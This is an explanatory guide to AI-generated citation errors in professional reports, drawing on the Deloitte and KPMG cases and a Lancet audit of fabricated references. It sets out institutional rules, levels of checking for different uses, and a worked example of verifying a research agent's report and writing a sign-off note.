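In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the system that automatically penalises job seekers who don't meet their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, and the 237-page final report is dated 4 July 2025.

Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released show that its staff had raised broken links in 11 footnotes and some problems with page numbers three days earlier. They didn't raise the invented books and articles, which had no links to test.

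Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors in Deloitte's report after it was published, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. The first was a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. Rudge had never heard of the book, and its title seemed outside her field. He alerted the media, and a journalist wrote to Deloitte and the department in August.

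| Error in the report | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|
| Two books that Crawford never wrote, one of them cited in six footnotes | Search the publisher's catalogue |
| A journal article that doesn't exist | Look in that volume of the journal |
| A real article under the wrong title, cited for a recommendation it may argue against | Find and read the article |
| A judge's words from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has neither | Open the order |
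| A case number that belongs to an unrelated migration case | Look up the number |

Deloitte first assured the department that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". Five days later the journalist asked about the invented words attributed to the judge, and Deloitte eventually had to rewrite its summary of the case.

In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released, Deloitte blamed the errors on two tasks at the end of the project. Its staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool, running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, to shorten an existing summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. They gave the tools a full list of sources and reviewed the output but missed some errors. The letter doesn't mention a research agent. Two footnotes contain stray text such as "dewr.gov.au+2", which resembles the source labels in a chatbot's search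 results. Someone may have pasted text from a chatbot, but Deloitte hasn't confirmed this.

The corrections also raise doubts about whether the original claims were based on sources. Six footnotes had cited different pages of the invented Crawford book. Deloitte replaced it in all six with the same chapter by three authors and gave no page numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*, Rudge said the revised report sometimes replaced one invented reference with five or more new ones. He took this as a sign that the original claims hadn't been based on any particular source. The misnamed article fits Deloitte's account better, since a formatting tool could have garbled a real title.

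The department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. In its letter (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025), it complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors. By then, Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. CFO Dive reported that the firm refunded over A$97,000, a little more than a fifth of the fee. The partner in charge was leaving the firm, according to HRD's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company*. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the government was also reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers.

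Deloitte says the corrections don't affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true of the findings about computer code, which didn't depend on legal scholarship. The claim is harder to accept for the legal analysis, because Deloitte misstated a court case to a department that needed to know whether its system followed the law.

### KPMG's report on AI agents

In October 2025, KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, from June 2026, found that only 5 of the KPMG report's 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources. Of the rest, 28 had altered titles or other false details, and 12 were too vague to match to a source.

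GPTZero sells tools for detecting AI-written text and invented citations, and its article advertises them. The company says its citation checker catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations, but admits a higher rate of false alarms because the tool flags anything it can't verify online. The main finding doesn't depend on GPTZero alone, since Tech Edition's *KPMG withdraws AI report after investigation uncovers widespread inaccuracies* reports that the Financial Times confirmed several of the errors and KPMG withdrew the report.

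GPTZero published two lists. In one it judged whether each reference was accurate, and in the other whether the source supported KPMG's claim. The table below combines them.

| Verdict on the reference | Citations | Source supports the claim | Supports part of it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure | 12 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucination | 16 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Unable to determine | 12 | Not judged | Not judged | Not judged |

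Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, while six of the 16 that GPTZero called hallucinations did. Many of those 16 were real web pages cited under the wrong title. A reader who only looked up the references would therefore have rejected some that fully supported their claims and accepted others that did not.

Reading the sources would have caught the more serious errors. KPMG cited a customer story about the Dutch telecoms company KPN as an example of AI agents, but the "agents" in the story are people. It also supported a claim about AI agents on Japanese railways with a 2019 press release that never mentions AI.

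GPTZero suspects that KPMG asked an AI research tool for examples of AI agents and copied the results without checking them. The pattern is consistent with this, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) describes which system was used and the extent of AI's involvement as unconfirmed. Withdrawing the report didn't stop its claims from circulating. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper had covered it, and GPTZero shows ChatGPT and Gemini citing it.

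### Invented references in medical papers

The Lancet, a medical journal, published an audit of 97.1 million references in biomedical papers. The auditors judged 4,046 of them fabricated, in 2,810 papers. That is about one reference in 24,000, but the rate rose from about 4 to 56.9 per 10,000 papers over the period audited.

If the earlier rate came entirely from other causes, and those causes stayed constant, something new would account for about 93 per cent of the later rate (52.9 of 56.9). Language models are the obvious candidate, because many researchers now use them and they readily invent plausible references. But the count can't show how any particular reference came about. Companies that sell fake papers may have become more active, and a real but obscure work can look invented if the databases don't list it.

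The audit also can't show which kind of tool was responsible. An author might have used a research agent, asked a chatbot for references, or written the paper and used AI only to format the bibliography, as Deloitte says its staff did. GPTZero told Fortune (2026) that about half of the papers with invented citations at the NeurIPS conference were probably written by AI or with heavy use of it. That estimate depends on AI detection, which critics say often produces false alarms.

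The audit counted only invented references. Citing real papers that don't support the claim is a separate problem, and probably a much larger one.

### What institutions require

Most institutions now allow AI in some form and hold a person or supplier responsible for the result. They differ more on disclosure and checking.

Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing in US federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 under the rule for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The High Court in London warned in 2025 that lawyers who cite fake cases could face contempt proceedings or a referral to the police.

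Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which advises authors not to cite AI-generated material as a primary source. An author can use a research agent's report to find a study, but has to read and cite the study itself. Four organisations that set standards for evidence reviews, including Cochrane, issued a joint position on AI in 2025.

Australia tightened its rules for suppliers after the Deloitte case. Its Department of Finance added contract clauses for work in which the client agrees to the use of AI. The government also plans to make suppliers on two large panels declare any planned use of AI when they quote for work, according to the Oberon Review. Suppliers that break the government's code of conduct can lose a contract or be excluded from a tender, according to the department's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026).

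| Institution | Disclosure of AI use | Who is responsible | What they must do | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Some courts and judges require it | The lawyer who signs | Make a reasonable inquiry | Fines and other sanctions |
| Journals following the ICMJE | On submission | The human authors | Review the AI's output | Correction or retraction |
| arXiv, which hosts papers before peer review | Significant use | Every author | In computer science, get review articles through peer review first | Refusal of the paper |
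| Cochrane and its partners | When AI makes or suggests judgements | The review's authors | Show that AI doesn't weaken the methods | Refusal of the review |
| Australian government | When quoting for work, under the new plan | The supplier | Use approved tools, check output and keep detailed records | Exclusion or a cancelled contract |

These rules change often, so anyone submitting work should read the current version.

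### Whether the rules change behaviour

There is little evidence that the rules change what people do. Deloitte had trained the whole team to compare AI output with source material and had a policy on telling clients about AI use, but its staff missed errors and broke the policy. Lawyers have continued to cite invented cases in court filings since the 2023 fine. More lawyers also use AI now, so the number of these filings can't show whether the fines deterred anyone.

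Official records of breaches may not help either. The three reports that Australia's finance department has produced on large consultancy contracts list no breaches of its code of conduct. But they cover only contracts worth at least A$2 million, which excludes Deloitte's.

A better test would compare how many invented references appear in two similar journals, one of which starts looking up every reference before publication. Disclosing AI use seems unlikely to reduce errors much on its own, since readers still have to find out which sentences are wrong. Australia's requirement to keep detailed records is more promising because a buyer can ask to see them.

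### How much to check for each use

The same report can be good enough for casual reading but unsafe to use in court. The levels below are a starting point, since nobody has tested them as a set.

| Use | Minimum checks |
|---|---|
| Background reading | Open the source of any claim before repeating it to someone else |
| Internal decision | Test every cited address. Check all decisive claims against the original records. Check about 60 other sentences at random. Search for missing evidence and for the opposite conclusion |
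| Publication | Do all of the above, look up every reference, compare every quotation with the original, and check or cut every remaining factual sentence. Disclose the use of AI where the publisher requires it |
| Medical or legal use | Have someone qualified read every source behind the advice in full, confirm that each law or guideline is current, and repeat the search in a specialist database |

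For medical or legal use, the report is only a list of leads. A qualified person writes the advice from the sources, because an automated checker passes roughly one unsupported claim in five, and a patient or client may not be able to recover from a mistake.

A small internal decision needs less checking than a publication does. Someone choosing a meeting room can check only the claims that would decide the choice, but a company spending millions should check the report as thoroughly as if it were going to publish it.

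### Repair, reject or start again

A checker can repair a report if she can find the errors and the conclusion still holds after she corrects them. She should change the sentence to fit the evidence. Looking for a new source to support the old sentence is riskier, because she will tend to find pages that agree with it and stop there.

She should reject the report for its intended use if several decisive claims fail, or if an important quotation or source is invented. An invented source for a minor point is less serious, but still a reason to look up all the other references. She should also reject the report if she can't verify a decisive claim in any other way, or if her sample doesn't show that the error rate is within the limit she set.

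Starting again makes sense when the agent researched the wrong question or missed most of the evidence, because editing sentences won't fix either problem. The new run needs a corrected plan, and a different product or a person may do better than the same agent.

### A decision on the heat-pump report

Suppose the landlord's checks of her 200-sentence report gave these results.

| Check | Result |
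|---|---|
| 60 cited pages | 58 open, one survives in an archive, and one can't be found anywhere |
| 12 decisive claims | Ten hold. One had the wrong source, but the programme's rules confirm it. The net cost of $11,000 is wrong because each owner can claim only ten rebates |
| 60 background sentences | Three are wrong, for unrelated reasons |
| Search for omissions | The city pays owners a further $2,000 per house |

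She can't use the report as it stands, because its central figure is wrong for 30 of her 40 houses. But she can repair the conclusion, because the city's payments would lower the average cost per house from $13,250 to $11,250, which is under her limit of $12,000.

The purchase now depends on the city's programme, so she has to check it as carefully as the first one. To stay under the limit, she needs the city to pay for at least 26 houses, since 25 would bring the average to exactly $12,000. If the city refuses to pay for houses that receive the other rebate, it would still pay for the remaining 30, and the average would be $11,750. A cap of ten houses per owner, like the one in the first programme, would make the purchase too expensive.

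If the city confirms in writing that it will cover at least 26 houses, she can order the heat pumps. She shouldn't forward the report to other landlords, because about six errors probably remain in the sentences she hasn't checked. For a newsletter, she could write a page using only the claims she has verified.

She would need to start again if the agent had planned its research around homeowners who live in their houses.

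### What a reviewer's name is worth

Organisations often require a named person to approve AI-assisted work. This makes clear who is responsible for errors, but it protects readers only if that person has enough time and knowledge to find them.

Checking the landlord's 12 decisive claims takes 72 minutes, at six minutes each. A manager who sets aside an hour can't finish those, let alone the random sample. If he signs anyway, the next reader may assume he checked everything and check less herself.

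Rudge recognised the invented book at once because he knew Crawford's work. Someone outside the field could have discovered that it was invented by searching the publisher's catalogue, but would have had no particular reason to check. Knowing a neighbouring subject may not be enough either. In the *DeepFact* pilot, it was not enough for a specialist checking a report just outside their own branch.

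More senior approval doesn't by itself ensure that a report is correct. A deputy secretary at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations asked for a Deloitte partner's "personal assurance" that the firm would verify the corrected report. Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a review of it. The published version needed further corrections in February 2026, according to the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

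A reviewer needs hours set aside for the work, access to the sources and the authority to reject the report. If nobody available knows the subject, the organisation should pay a specialist to check the claims its decision depends on, or use the report only as background.

### What to write in a sign-off note

A sign-off note should let a later reader see what someone checked and what they left alone. The landlord's might look like this.

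| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question and permitted use | Whether to replace 40 gas furnaces this year. For her own decision only |
| Tool | Product, model if shown, date of the run, and location of the saved record |
| Checks | All 60 addresses, all 12 decisive claims, 60 of the other 188 sentences at random, and a search for omissions |
| Errors | Net cost wrong, one decisive claim with the wrong source, three background errors, one untraceable page, one missing programme |
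| Corrections | Net cost recalculated as $11,250 if the city pays for every house |
| Not checked | 128 background sentences, of which about six are probably wrong |
| Checker | The landlord, nine hours, no training in heating. Another owner who made the same change gave his view before seeing the report |
| Decision | Order if the city confirms payment for at least 26 houses. Don't circulate the report |
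| Expiry | 31 December, when the first rebate programme closes |

The note should name who did each check and who made the decision, because in a company they are often different people. It should also list the pages they opened and when, since a rebate page can change within a week.

The "not checked" field is the easiest to leave out and may be the most useful to the next reader. If the employment department's July 2025 email covered everything its staff had checked, an honest note would have shown that they checked the links and page numbers but not whether the cited books existed.
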